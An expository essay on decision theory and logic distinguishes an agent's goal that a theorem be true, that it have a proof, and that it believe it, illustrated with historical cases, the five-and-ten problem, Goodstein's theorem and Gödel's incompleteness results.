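# Wanting a Theorem to Be True, Wanting Its Proof, and Wanting to Believe It

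## What are the three goals, and how do they come apart?

An agent, meaning anything that chooses its actions, can have at least three goals about a mathematical statement. It may want the statement to be true, want to have a proof of it, or want to believe it. A mathematician who hopes that a conjecture "works out" could mean any of these. But each goal can be met while the others are not, and they call for different actions. Distinguishing them takes a little logic, to define a proof, and a little decision theory, to define a goal.

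### Statements, proofs and credences

The Greek letter φ (phi) stands for the statement in question. For example, φ could be Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians normally take such a statement to be true or false regardless of what anyone thinks about it.

A proof is an argument that establishes φ. Proofs in journals skip steps that a trained reader can fill in, so judging them takes some skill. Logicians remove the need for skill with a formal system, which has a fixed set of starting statements (axioms) and fixed rules for deriving new statements from old ones. One familiar rule lets you derive "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A formal proof of φ is a finite list of lines that ends in φ, where each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule.

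Checking such a list requires no insight, so a program called a proof checker can do it. Lean, a well-known example, requires the author to make every definition and inference explicit and then checks the steps mechanically, as Live Science's *AI just verified a proof that earned one of math's most prestigious prizes* explains.

A formal system is sound if it proves only true statements, so anyone who holds a valid proof of φ in a sound system can be certain that φ is true. But a true statement may have a proof that nobody has found, and some true statements have no proof in a given system.

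Credence, or degree of belief, runs from 0 (certain that φ is false) to 1 (certain that φ is true). Logic already settles whether a mathematical statement is true, but reasoners with limited time haven't worked out everything that logic settles, so a credence such as 0.7 can fairly describe their state. This is usually called logical uncertainty.

### Three utility functions

To define a goal, one gives its satisfaction condition: the circumstances in which the agent has what it wants. Everyday reports of wants are too loose for this. Baumann, in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, has the example of Mary, who wants her friends' quarrel to end but doesn't want to end it by shooting them. "I want this theorem settled" leaves just as much open. A utility function closes the gaps by attaching a number to each way things could turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent likes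 better. The three goals then look like this:

- Truth goal: U = 1 if φ is true, and U = 0 otherwise.
- Proof goal: U = 1 if the agent holds a valid proof of φ in a stated formal system, and U = 0 otherwise.
- Belief goal: U = c(φ), where c(φ) is the agent's credence in φ.

The belief goal can be satisfied by degrees. Raising one's credence in φ from 0.6 to 0.9 is a gain of 0.3, whatever the facts about φ. The truth goal and the proof goal are each either fully satisfied or not satisfied at all. The truth goal's condition also doesn't refer to the agent. Fermat's Last Theorem was true before there were any mathematicians, and a truth goal about it would be fully satisfied even if the person who held it never learned that the theorem had been proved.

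The truth goal and the belief goal are different, but decision theory can make them look identical. A standard agent maximises *expected* utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by how probable the agent thinks they are. For the truth goal, that average is 1 × c(φ) + 0 × (1 − c(φ)), which equals c(φ), the same quantity the belief goal is concerned with.

Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 in φ, and a hypnotist offers to raise it to 1 without supplying any evidence. An agent with the truth goal uses its current credence to estimate whether φ is true. It thinks φ has a 0.7 chance of being true whether or not it accepts, so the hypnosis is worth nothing to it. For an agent with the belief goal, the later credence is itself the payoff, so the hypnosis is worth 0.3.

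### A satisfied desire and a satisfied desirer

The word "satisfied" can cause confusion here because it has two meanings. A desire is satisfied when the world is as the agent wanted it to be, while a person is satisfied when they stop wanting and feel content. The difference is easy to miss because both usually happen at once. Baumann calls the first "fulfilment" and the second "satisfaction", and uses an example to show that each can occur without the other. Annie might want a ham sandwich, eat one and still be hungry, so that her desire is fulfilled but she isn't satisfied. She might also be satisfied without fulfilment, if she gets cheese instead and likes it better than she would have liked the ham.

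In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell tried to define what a desire is for by what makes the wanting stop. A hungry animal moves about restlessly until it eats, and then it settles down. Russell called such a stretch of activity a behaviour-cycle and identified the thing desired with the result that ends the cycle. The definition is attractive because it applies to animals without crediting them with thoughts about food, and it allows for people who are wrong about what they want.

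Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that Russell's definition counts whatever ends a desire as the thing desired. Suppose I want an apple, and somebody punches me in the stomach so hard that I lose my appetite. The punch ended my desire, so by Russell's definition it was what I wanted all along. Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, traces this objection to Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Remarks* and considers it very powerful.

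Russell might reply that the punch merely interrupts the cycle, since his definition makes an exception for cycles interrupted by death, accident or some new cycle. Griffin also suggests a repair on Russell's behalf, which is to define the object of desire as whatever *tends* to end cycles of that kind. Searches for apples don't tend to end in punches. But this repair requires already knowing which cycles are searches for apples, which the definition was supposed to explain. Baumann finds a similar circularity in the word "accident", because what counts as an accident depends on what the animal was trying to do. The objection therefore seems to stand. The content of a want determines what a person wants, regardless of what brings relief.

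The apple example also works with a theorem. Suppose a number theorist badly wants φ to be true. A correct proof would bring her peace. So would a fallacious proof whose error she couldn't spot, a false report from a colleague she trusts, or a blow to the head that ended her interest in numbers. Only the truth of φ satisfies her truth goal. The false report might satisfy a belief goal, if she had one, because it would raise her credence, but the blow to the head wouldn't. So a belief goal is more than a wish for peace of mind. It has its own satisfaction condition, which is a state of the believer.

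Russell observed that we want many things we can't bring about, and that we readily settle for believing we have them. He thought "the much easier operation of believing" gives us a good part of the contentment that having them would, but never quite removes the original discomfort. One can accept this psychological observation without accepting his definition of desire.

It is unclear whether a desire that fades before it is fulfilled has been frustrated. In an example from *Desire and Satisfaction*, Tom wants to eat, loses the desire and goes to bed without eating. His desire doesn't seem to have been frustrated, but the standard view implies that it was, because it holds that a desire is satisfied if its content comes true and frustrated otherwise. Perhaps some desires carry a tacit condition, "provided I still want it". The three utility functions above have no such condition, so each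 assigns its number whether or not the agent still cares.

### Four cases from the history of mathematics

If credence is counted as either high or low, there are eight conceivable combinations of truth, proof and belief. Soundness rules out the two in which an agent has a valid proof of a false statement, and the other six are possible. The cases below involve journal proofs rather than formal ones, but they show the pattern well enough.

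Pierre de Fermat wrote what is now called Fermat's Last Theorem in the margin of a book in about 1637. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, but it had a gap, which he closed with Richard Taylor's help in September 1994. The proof was published in 1995. Most number theorists had expected the theorem to be true long before then. So in 1990, a truth goal about it was satisfied, a belief goal was largely satisfied, and a proof goal was not. Wiles's proof satisfied the proof goal but changed nothing for someone who cared only that the theorem be true.

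Leonhard Euler proposed a bolder relative of Fermat's claim in 1769. He conjectured that it takes at least n nth powers to add up to another nth power, for any n above 2, so that no four fifth powers could sum to a fifth power. Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on sums of like powers*, reported what a direct search on a CDC 6600 computer had turned up:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

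Both sides equal 61,917,364,224. Anyone who was confident of the conjecture before 1966 had met their goal of believing it, but their goal that it be true had failed from the start. The computer found a counterexample that already held in Euler's lifetime.

The four-colour theorem is true, but the argument Alfred Kempe published for it in 1879 was flawed. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border never match. Kempe supposed that some map needs five colours and took the smallest such map, which must contain a country with at most five neighbours. He removed that country, coloured the rest with four colours (which is possible, since the rest is a smaller map), and tried to put the country back. If its neighbours already used all four colours, he looked for a chain of countries that alternated between two colours and swapped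 those colours along the chain, which could free a colour for the missing country. The argument fails when the country has five neighbours, where he needed two swaps at once.

Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that two simultaneous swaps can interfere with each other. He rescued enough of the argument to prove that *five* colours always suffice, but the four-colour claim became a conjecture again after eleven years as a theorem. According to Sipka's *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*, both Kempe and the mathematical community had taken the argument for a proof, and MacTutor's *The four colour theorem* records that it brought him great acclaim. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, and the timeline at Theorem of the Day lists a formalised proof by 2005.

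The four colour theorem was true throughout the 1880s and people believed it, but nobody had a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem was in the same position in 1990, except that number theorists knew they lacked a proof, whereas Kempe's readers thought they had one. An agent can therefore be mistaken about whether its own proof goal is satisfied.

Kurt Heegner's case is the opposite. He worked on number systems made by adding the square root of a negative number to the ordinary fractions. Some of these systems have class number one, which means that their whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, as ordinary whole numbers do. In 1801 Carl Friedrich Gauss conjectured that his list of such systems, which has nine in modern terms, was complete. Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot proved in 1934 that there could be at most one more. Heegner, an outsider to the profession, ruled out the tenth in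 *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* (1952).

Hardly anybody accepted Heegner's proof. Bruno Schoeneberg, who reviewed the paper in 1954, found the proofs unintelligible in several places. Stark (2007), in *The Gauss Class-Number Problems*, recalls that people at a 1963 conference in Boulder reaffirmed the view that Heegner was wrong. The usual complaint was that he had relied on an unproved conjecture of Heinrich Weber's. Stark calls this "absolutely false" for the class-number proof. Heegner died in 1965. Alan Baker and Harold Stark then published their own solutions, and interest in Heegner's paper revived. Birch (2004), in *Heegner Points*, recalls hearing in 1966 that the paper was wrong, but he had to read Weber's textbook before he could judge. By the end of 1967 he had decided that Heegner was right.

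In a 2011 review of *Diophantine analysis and modular forms*, Patterson grants that some of the scepticism was justified, because Heegner was terse and gave hints where readers needed arguments. Stark says the method could at least be turned into a fully valid proof. Whether that means Heegner held a proof depends on how strictly one reads "held".

People could also doubt Heegner's paper without doubting φ. Stark's early calculations had shown that a tenth system, if there was one, would involve a number with about ten million digits, which gave people little reason to expect one. Confidence in φ is different from confidence that a given argument proves φ, and the belief goal concerns only confidence in φ. Still, someone judging by reputation would have thought in 1885 that Kempe had a proof, and in 1960 that Heegner did not.

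### Wanting φ and wanting to know whether φ

Many mathematicians would say they have none of these three goals, and instead want to know *whether* Euler's conjecture is true. This is a separate goal, and the difference shows when the conjecture turns out to be false. Suppose someone in 1966 has a credence of 0.9 in the conjecture, then checks Lander and Parkin's counterexample and drops to 0. If her goal was to believe the conjecture, her utility has fallen by 0.9. If her goal was for it to be true, she has lost nothing, though she has learned that her utility was 0 all along. If she wanted to know whether it was true, she has fully achieved her goal.

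An accuracy goal rewards credence for matching the facts, whether φ is true or false, so it treats φ and its negation alike. The three goals defined above all favour φ, and none of them rewards a refutation.

Agents with the three goals can be expected to differ over three practices: belief tampering, testimony, and reliance on proof checkers. Belief tampering means changing one's own beliefs, or the evidence they rest on, in a way that doesn't track the truth. The hypnotist's offer was an example, and how much an agent gains by accepting it depends on its goal. Testimony is someone's word that φ is true or proved, which the hearer accepts without going through the proof. Most people who believed Kempe's result presumably relied on testimony, as did most who disbelieved Heegner's. How far an agent with each goal must depend on proof checkers became a pressing question in November 2026, with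 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to roughly 17 million lines of code, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

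## Can an agent make a theorem true?

An agent with a truth goal can almost never do anything to achieve it, because φ was already true or false before the agent wanted it to be true. There are exceptions, and the general rule depends on what it means to want a mathematical statement to be true.

### Wishing and deliberating

No unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square (in modern terms, √2 is irrational). In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle gives this as an example of something no sensible person deliberates about.

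Aristotle uses "deliberation" to mean working out how to get something by one's own efforts. A doctor takes for granted the end of healing her patient and works backwards through the means until she reaches something she can do now. If she meets an impossibility on the way, she gives up the search. No such chain of means could bring about an eternal truth or change the past, and Aristotle remarks that nobody chooses to have sacked Troy.

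People can wish for things they can't choose, such as immortality, which is impossible, or a particular athlete's victory, which isn't up to them. So someone could wish that the diagonal and side of a square had a common measure, but couldn't choose it. Aristotle also says that mathematical investigation is not deliberation. A geometer may work very hard on the diagonal, but she is trying to find out what is true of it, and her work doesn't change it.

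Philosophers still disagree about whether such a wish counts as a desire. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) raises a problem case: someone desires that pi be a rational number, but no action seems suited to bringing that about. Defenders of the theory can reply that this person merely wishes it, or that the disposition exists but reasonable people are unlikely ever to act on it. Whether we call it a desire matters little here, because a utility function can assign 1 to φ's being true without implying that the agent has any influence over φ.

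### Why every act scores the same

Decision theory has its own version of Aristotle's point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes acts, which the decision-maker can perform, from states, which influence the outcome but lie outside the decision-maker's control. Carrying an umbrella is an act and rain is a state. For an ordinary mathematical statement, the truth of φ is a state too. For a truth goal, expected utility equals credence in φ, as the previous section showed, so an act *a* has the expected utility

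EU(*a*) = P(φ | *a*),

where P(φ | *a*) is the agent's credence in φ on the supposition that it does *a*. If φ doesn't depend on what the agent does, this equals its present credence p for every act.

If p is 0.7, spending a year searching for a proof has an expected utility of 0.7, and so does visiting a hypnotist, buying a warehouse full of computers, or going fishing. Caring more about φ doesn't break the tie, because an agent that values the truth of φ at a million instead of 1 will score every option at 700,000. When several acts tie for best, expected utility theory permits any of them, so the agent may search for a proof, but it has no reason to. Any other independent interest, even a faint preference for saving electricity, will decide everything the agent does, because adding the same p to every option doesn't change their order.

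Unlike most goals, a pure truth goal gives an agent no use for money, computing power or knowledge.

The agent can't do better than 0.7 by raising p, as the hypnotist from the previous section offered to do, because it has to choose with the credence it has now and it knows that hypnosis has no bearing on φ. Holding a match under a thermometer raises the reading, but it doesn't help someone who wants a warm house and knows about the match. The hypnotised agent would have no new reason to be pleased with its choice either, because it would score every act at 1, including refusing.

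Searching for a proof is a more respectable way to change p, but it doesn't change whether φ is true either. The agent's credence might rise to 1 because it finds a proof, or drop to 0 because it finds a counterexample, though an honest search leaves credence unchanged on average. This assumes that finding a proof doesn't make φ true, which philosophers who think mathematical truth consists in proof would dispute.

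The derivation also assumes that the agent's acts provide no evidence about φ. If mathematicians tend to take up a conjecture only when they have a hunch that it's true, then an agent's starting work on φ is weak evidence for φ, and P(φ | search) could be slightly higher than p. Evidential decision theory would then favour the search, because it ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that they had been performed. Causal decision theory would not, since it counts only what an act brings about. In most cases the agent can avoid the dispute by first taking its own hunch into account, after which its decision to search is no further evidence about φ.

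### What does someone who wants φ want?

One influential theory identifies a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses, with the set of possible worlds where it is true. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been. The proposition that it is raining in Paris is the set of worlds with rain in Paris. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so they all express the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) points out that Fermat's Last Theorem then means the same as "If Rome is in Italy, then Rome is in Italy". On this theory, anyone who wants Fermat's Last Theorem to be true also wants 2 + 2 to equal 4. False mathematical statements hold in no possible world, so they too all express the same proposition, and anyone who hoped in 1960 that Euler's conjecture was true was hoping for the same thing as someone who hopes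 that 2 + 3 = 6.

Robert Stalnaker, who defends the possible-worlds theory, replies that people who doubt a mathematical truth are in doubt about language, because they haven't realised that the sentence expresses the proposition that is true in every world. The usual objection concerns Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A mathematician who wonders whether it's true knows what "even", "sum" and "prime" mean, so her doubt is about numbers rather than language.

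Stalnaker's reply fares no better with wants. If wanting Goldbach's conjecture to be true were wanting a sentence to express a truth, a mathematician could get what she wants by changing the language. If "prime" meant "odd number", the sentence would express a truth that a child can check, since any even number above 2 is 1 plus another odd number. No mathematician would be satisfied by this, because the words would express a different statement, and the original would be as true or false as before. Stalnaker could insist that the words keep their present meanings, but given those meanings and the rules of grammar, what the whole sentence expresses is no longer contingent, and the original problem returns.

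Another response is to add impossible worlds, which represent ways that things could *not* have been. Nolan recounts in *Impossibility and Impossible Worlds* that theorists wondered whether they needed such worlds almost as soon as logicians began to use possible ones. He proposed that for every impossibility, there is an impossible world that represents it as true. There is then a world where Fermat's Last Theorem fails but 2 + 2 is still 4, and someone who wants the theorem to be true wants not to be in that world. Impossible worlds also make sense of a credence of 0.7 in a mathematical truth φ. The agent puts the other 0.3 in worlds where φ fails, without knowing that those worlds are impossible.

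Allowing impossible worlds removes logical structure from the theory. In a possible world, if "A and B" is true, then A is true. Berto and Jago, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009), ask which such rules must hold in impossible worlds, and find it hard to defend any beyond the trivial one that A follows from A. If one rule of logic can fail in some world, it's unclear why any other rule couldn't fail in another. But if every rule can fail, the theory no longer explains why someone who wants both A and B to be true should want A to be true. Jago has suggested that a rational agent leaves open only impossibilities that aren't obvious. Such an agent may leave open that Fermat's Last Theorem is false, but not that 0 = 1. The theory then needs an account of obviousness, and the length of the shortest proof doesn't seem to be a good measure of it.

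Bjerring and Schwarz's *Granularity problems* concludes that adding impossible worlds would mean abandoning most of what made the possible-worlds framework attractive. Jago's *Are Impossible Worlds Trivial?* defends the need for them. Timothy Williamson suspects that the intuitions behind the project are unreliable, because people draw similar distinctions between sentences that differ only by a synonym. For example, they readily agree that Vera is a vixen because she is a female fox, but not that she is a female fox because she is a vixen.

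People hope for one conjecture and not another, so some account of the difference is necessary. But the indifference result doesn't depend on which account is right, because the acts tie in each case. If all mathematical truths are one proposition, then a true φ has probability 1 and every act scores 1, while if φ is false, every act scores 0. With impossible worlds, every act scores p.

Practical work on reasoning under logical uncertainty can also proceed without an answer. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes logical induction, a method that gives each arithmetical sentence a price, as if it were a stock. The prices change from day to day while a slow deductive process proves theorems. The price of φ serves as a credence. Because the method attaches this credence to a sentence, two sentences that are true in all the same worlds can have different prices until someone has worked out the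 connection.

### Paperclips, but only if φ

The truth of a statement can matter a great deal to an agent that also wants something else. For example, an agent might want to make paperclips only if φ is true, gaining 1 unit of utility for each paperclip it makes if φ is true and losing 1 for each if φ is false. It has enough wire for 100 paperclips, and its credence in φ is 0.7. Its expected utilities are as follows.

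- Make no paperclips: 0.
- Make 100 paperclips straight away: 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40.
- Find out whether φ is true, then make 100 if it is and none if it isn't: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70.

The agent should be willing to give up to 30 paperclips' worth of utility to learn whether φ is true. It now has a reason to do mathematics, and perhaps to buy computers for it. A refutation would be as useful as a proof in the sense that the agent could use either to decide what to do. In this respect the agent resembles the person with the accuracy goal, though it values knowing whether φ is true only for the sake of paperclips.

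The agent has no reason to visit the hypnotist, and it may have a reason to stay away. If its credence in φ were 0.4, making 100 paperclips would have an expected utility of 40 − 60 = −20, so it would make none. Hypnosis would convince it of φ, and it would then make all 100, which by its current credence is an expected loss of 20. At a credence of 0.7, the agent would make the paperclips anyway, but hypnosis would still do harm, because once the agent was certain of φ it would see no point in checking whether φ is true.

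Whether the truth of φ affects the agent's decisions depends on how its utility function combines φ with paperclips. If the agent gets 1 for the truth of φ plus 1 for each paperclip, φ doesn't affect its decisions, as with the agent that liked to save electricity. If each paperclip is worth 1 when φ is true and nothing when φ is false, the expected utility of making n paperclips is p × n, where p is the agent's credence in φ. If p is above 0, the agent should make as many as it can, and it still has no reason to investigate φ. The truth of φ affects its choice only if the best act when φ is true differs from the best act when φ is false. That happens if paperclips do harm when φ is false, or if the wire has some other use.

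Even in these cases, the agent doesn't influence φ. It treats φ the way a traveller deciding whether to take an umbrella treats rain. In Aristotle's terms, it deliberates about paperclips and investigates φ.

### Statements about one's own program

Some mathematical statements are about what an agent will do. If program A takes no input and uses no randomness, its code fully determines its output, so "Program A outputs 1" is a mathematical statement, just as "17 × 3 = 51" is, although it may take more work to check. Suppose the agent is program A, can output either 1 or 2, and has a truth goal about that statement. Outputting 1 gives it a utility of 1, and outputting 2 gives it 0. The acts no longer tie, because the statement's truth depends on the act.

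Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, built a general theory around cases like this, which came to be called updateless decision theory. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm with source code S and to consider what follows from each output S might return. The output affects any program that calls S as a subroutine, and any program that calls a different subroutine that always gives the same answers as S. Dai allows for agents with preferences about mathematics itself. Such an agent would try to "optimize" the parts of mathematics that logically depend on its decisions and that it can reason about.

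Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, explains how an agent can control something that is already determined. His example is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take one box or two. The first box contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Nesov writes the whole situation as a program, world(), which runs the agent's program once to make the prediction and again to make the choice. The world program has no inputs or adjustable settings, so its output is a fixed number. But the agent can usually prove two things about it:

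- If the agent's output is 1 (take only the second box), the world's output is 1,000,000.
- If the agent's output is 2 (take both), the world's output is 1,000.

The agent normally can't work out in advance which output it will give, because working that out *is* making the decision. So it can decide whether "the agent outputs 1" is true, and therefore whether "world() outputs 1,000,000" is true, even though both follow from code written beforehand.

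Whether this amounts to *making* a theorem true depends partly on what "making" means. The agent doesn't change the statement from false to true, since there was never a time when program A output 2. Someone with a faster computer could have run a copy of A and known the answer first. Still, the answer depends on how A weighs its options, and it might have been different if A had been an agent with a different goal. This connects A to the theorem more closely than anyone is connected to a fact about the diagonal of a square. Aristotle held that we deliberate only about things that our efforts can bring about and that could be otherwise. A's efforts do bring about its output, but the output could be otherwise only in the sense that A can't rule out either output before it has decided.

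This sort of control doesn't extend far. Goldbach's conjecture has no known connection to the output of any agent's decision procedure, so no agent can settle it by choosing. An agent can control a compound statement such as "Goldbach's conjecture is true or program A outputs 1", but only through the second half. If the agent instead wants "Program A outputs 1 if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true" to be true, it has to find out whether the conjecture is true and choose its output to match. If it assigns the conjecture probability p, outputting 1 has an expected utility of p and outputting 2 has one of 1 − p. This is a pure truth goal, but it gives the agent the same reason to do number theory that the paperclip maker had.

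### The five-and-ten problem

To choose its output sensibly, an agent must work out what would follow from outputs it won't give. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes a way to do this by proof. The agent searches for theorems of the form "if I output A, the world outputs U", and picks the A with the highest U. All but one of the outputs it considers are impossible, given its code, but the agent makes the premise of the theorem it selects true by giving that output.

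In standard logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false, and this can lead an agent to choose badly even when the choice is very simple. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The universe program outputs the amount that the agent takes. The agent looks for a proof that taking the $5 yields some amount x and taking the $10 yields some amount y, with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, contrary to what one would expect.

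To see why, let P be the sentence "If the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. Then the agent will find it and take the 5.
2. If the agent takes the 5, the first half of P is true, because it does get 5. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the 10.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this much by studying its own code.
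4. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P itself.
5. So P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though its logic is valid. P is true, and the agent's own choice makes its second half true. More thinking doesn't help, because a sufficiently long search caused the problem.

Using probabilities instead of proofs does not by itself solve the problem. Standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so an agent that knew its own code would be certain of its own action. MIRI, a research institute where much of this work began, makes this point in its web version of *Embedded Agency*. The agent would give the other action probability 0, so its credence in anything *given* that action would be 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Adding a little uncertainty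 makes the number defined but not necessarily sensible. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left-hand path, and believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It will expect going right to be a disaster, so it will keep going left.

Better proof-searching rules help in some cases. An agent that looks for the shortest proofs first will take the $10 here, because the legitimate proofs are very short. But if the universe program is harder to predict, a spurious proof may be the shortest. A reply to a comment on Nesov's post suggests a "chicken rule", under which the agent performs any action as soon as it proves that it won't perform it. In a consistent system, the agent can then never prove that an action is impossible, which removes that source of vacuous theorems.

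However, true advice can still be bad. A commenter on Slepnev's post imagines a world where action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, and an adviser that is almost certain of two statements, "action 1 implies a payoff of 1" and "action 2 implies a payoff of 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements turn out to be true, but the agent has lost 995 by relying on them.

An agent with a pure truth goal about its own output is safe from the five-and-ten trap, at least if it considers only the two values that its utility can take. It would choose the wrong output only if it had a proof that this output yields more than the other, and therefore yields 1. It would then give that output and get 0, making the proof's conclusion false, which soundness rules out. The trap requires an outcome between the worst and the best, as $5 is. Mixed goals allow many such outcomes.

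Programs that reason about copies of themselves are another case. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), whose results have all passed the proof checker Lean, studies DupocBot, a program that cooperates with another program only if it can prove, within a fixed limit, that the other will cooperate. When DupocBot meets its own copy, the statement it's trying to prove is true only if its own search succeeds. By contrast, a geometer's failure to prove a theorem about the diagonal doesn't make the theorem false.

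## Is being true the same as being provable?

A geometer who can't prove a true statement may have missed the proof, or her formal system may not contain one. A system can also prove a false statement without ever contradicting itself. So either goal, truth or proof, can be met without the other, however carefully she checks her work. Some philosophers reply that mathematical truth is itself a matter of proof, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks or doesn't exist.

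### A truth that Peano arithmetic can't prove

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard formal system for whole numbers. Its axioms cover addition and multiplication and allow proof by induction. If 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

Reuben Goodstein proved a theorem in 1944 about sequences of whole numbers. To build one, write the starting number as a sum of powers of 2, and write any exponents the same way. Change every 2 to a 3, then subtract 1. Write the result using powers of 3, change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1 again, and so on. Goodstein's theorem states that every such sequence eventually reaches 0.

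The sequence that starts at 3 is short. Since 3 = 2 + 1, the first step gives 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. The next gives 4 − 1 = 3. The number is now smaller than the base, so changing the base has no effect, and the sequence runs down through 2 and 1 to 0. The sequence that starts at 4 looks very different:

| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
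| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |
| 7 | 109 | 2·7² + 7 + 4 | ω²·2 + ω + 4 |

This sequence does reach 0, but only after 3 × 2⁴⁰²⁶⁵³²¹¹ − 3 steps, a number with about 121 million digits.

The last column shows why the sequence can't rise for ever. Its entries are ordinals, which extend the order of the whole numbers. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the whole numbers, followed by ω + 1 and, much later, by ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. Changing the base from 3 to 4 doesn't affect the last column, because ω replaces either base. Subtracting 1 always lowers the ordinal. So the ordinals fall at every step, even while the numbers in the second column climb. A falling sequence of ordinals can't go on for ever, so the sequence of numbers must stop too, and it stops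 only at 0.

Kirby and Paris (1982), in *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic*, showed that PA can't prove this theorem. They trace the difficulty to the immense length of the sequences. The number of steps, as a function of the starting number, eventually outgrows every function that PA can prove always gives an answer. PA can still prove that the sequence from 4, or from any other particular starting number, reaches 0, but it can't prove that the sequences from all starting numbers do.

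A truth goal about Goodstein's theorem is therefore satisfied, but a proof goal that asks for a proof in PA never will be. Between 1944 and 1982, someone could have spent a career looking for such a proof, because no theorem had yet shown that none exists. Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, reports that Goodstein's original draft claimed that number theory couldn't prove the result. The referee, Paul Bernays, pointed out that the draft's version, which covered arbitrary ways of raising the base, couldn't be expressed in that system. Goodstein dropped the claim, although a slightly narrower version would have been correct.

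The same agent could meet its goal by switching to a stronger system, such as standard set theory, where the argument about ordinals works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns against concluding from results of this kind that some truths can't be proved at all. Any statement, true or false, has a proof in a system that adopts it as an axiom, so a proof goal has to name its system, and the choice matters.

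### Gödel's two theorems

Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that every system like PA leaves some truths unproved. Formulas and proofs are strings of symbols, so one can give each a code number, and "this is a proof of that" becomes a statement about numbers. Write ⌜A⌝ for the code number of the sentence A, and Prov(⌜A⌝) for "some number codes a proof of A in the system F". Gödel constructed a sentence G for which F proves

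G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝).

In words, G is true if and only if F doesn't prove it. If F did prove G, it would also prove Prov(⌜G⌝), since checking a proof is routine arithmetic. It would then prove ¬G as well and be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and G is therefore true. This is the main argument behind the first incompleteness theorem.

The second theorem concerns consistency itself. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and one can write this as Con(F) = ¬Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝). F can reproduce the argument of the last paragraph, which gives

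F ⊢ Con(F) → G,

where ⊢ means "proves". If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G, and no consistent F does that. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

### A consistent system that proves a falsehood

The second theorem makes it easy to build a system that is consistent but wrong. One such system, T, is PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA), "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent".

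If PA is consistent, so is T. A contradiction in T would mean that PA refutes ¬Con(PA) and therefore proves Con(PA), which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. Yet T's extra axiom, ¬Con(PA), is false, because PA is consistent. T proves it in one line, by stating the axiom, and a perfect proof checker would accept the proof because it follows T's rules.

T is consistent, even though one of its axioms is that some number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1. For each particular number, 0, 1, 2 and so on, T proves that it codes no such proof. But a formal proof has finitely many lines, so it can use only finitely many of these facts, and finitely many never contradict the claim that such a number exists. T holds only in non-standard models, which are structures that contain extra "infinite" numbers after all the ordinary ones. In these models, one of the extra numbers counts as the code of a proof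 of 0 = 1.

An agent with a proof goal about "PA is inconsistent" in T can score 1 immediately, while an agent with the truth goal scores 0. Watching T for contradictions before trusting it wouldn't help, since none will ever appear. The agent needs a sound theory, and soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency.

How much weaker depends on φ. Goldbach's conjecture is about every even number above 2, and plain arithmetic can settle any single case. If the conjecture were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and PA could prove that it was. So if a consistent system includes PA and proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of the same form. A proof that Goldbach's conjecture is *false* would require trusting the system beyond its consistency, because it might prove that a counterexample exists without producing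 one. T's false axiom likewise claims that something exists without producing an example.

### Can a system vouch for itself?

An agent that cares about truth but works with proofs would like a guarantee that whatever its system F proves is true. For each sentence A, it wants F to prove

Prov(⌜A⌝) → A.

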